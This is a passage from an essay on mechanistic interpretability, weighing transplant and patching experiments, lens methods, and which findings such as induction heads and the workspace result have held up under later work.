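- If the second part ignores the transplanted message, the network answers "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the network says "kitchen". If it combines the message with what it knows, the answer is "hospital".

In four small language models built around a workspace, the transplant produced the combined answer 97 percent of the time. Two other models differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers and the other combined information, but removing the connection had given the same result for both.

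The drop in accuracy after removing the J-space shows that information passes through it, but not what the rest of the model does with that information. Replacing France with China is more informative, because the same replacement led to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" in reply to different questions, which no single finished answer could have done.

The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers really lack such content or the lens fails to pick it up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) give some reason to suspect an artifact in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They prove that if activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be the best linear prediction of the model's average later state. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from departures from a normal distribution were largest in the early layers. The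 lens could therefore miss content in those layers, though the errors do not show that they contain any.

Yan and colleagues' explanation of why the lens works is hard to reconcile with Nanda's. Nanda thinks the lens does better than a linear prediction because a prediction also picks up related ideas that the model has yet to compute. If activations were normally distributed, the lens and the linear prediction would be identical, so any such advantage must come from the departure from normality that Yan and colleagues treat as an error. Researchers can leave this open and still accept that replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, just as biologists kept their observations when Abbe corrected the theory of the microscope.

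### Which claims last

In these cases, claims about what happens when researchers alter one component have held up best. Some of this durability is unsurprising, because repeating a patching run on the same network always gives the same score. The durability of the induction-head effect is more impressive, because researchers have found it in many models with different weights.

The effect of an intervention is less certain to carry over from one model to another. Swapping intermediate concepts worked in three Claude models but gave ambiguous results in Qwen. It is too early to say whether the models or the experiments explain the difference.

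Researchers have revised most accounts of whole mechanisms, usually because they were too broad or incomplete and seldom because they were simply false. For example, induction heads contribute to in-context learning alongside other heads, and the clock algorithm is one of at least two that networks learn for modular addition. The two-step account of how models answer questions about capitals has lasted better, perhaps because it specifies the steps but not which parts of the model carry them out.

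Labels vary most in how well they survive a change of theory. "Induction head" has lasted because researchers apply it to any head that passes a test on repeated text, so they could keep the name while changing their minds about what such heads compute. The word "stored" led people to think they knew where to edit, though the tracing experiments had not tested this. "Workspace" suggests modules and perhaps awareness, and is likely to cause more disagreement than the experiments it describes.

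These cases are a weak basis for a general conclusion about premise 4. Even if five randomly chosen findings all survived, the true survival rate could be as low as 55 percent, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. These five are also famous, and famous findings attract follow-up work partly because the first attempts to repeat them succeeded. A circuit that nobody could find again would probably have dropped out of the literature.

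The changes were also fairly small. Researchers replaced one algorithm or unit of analysis with another, but the field has not yet given up a theory as central as the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Researchers have had about five years to overturn the oldest of these findings, and five months to overturn the workspace result. A fairer test would take every circuit and feature reported in a given year, including the obscure ones, and count how many of them other groups can still detect with methods developed since.
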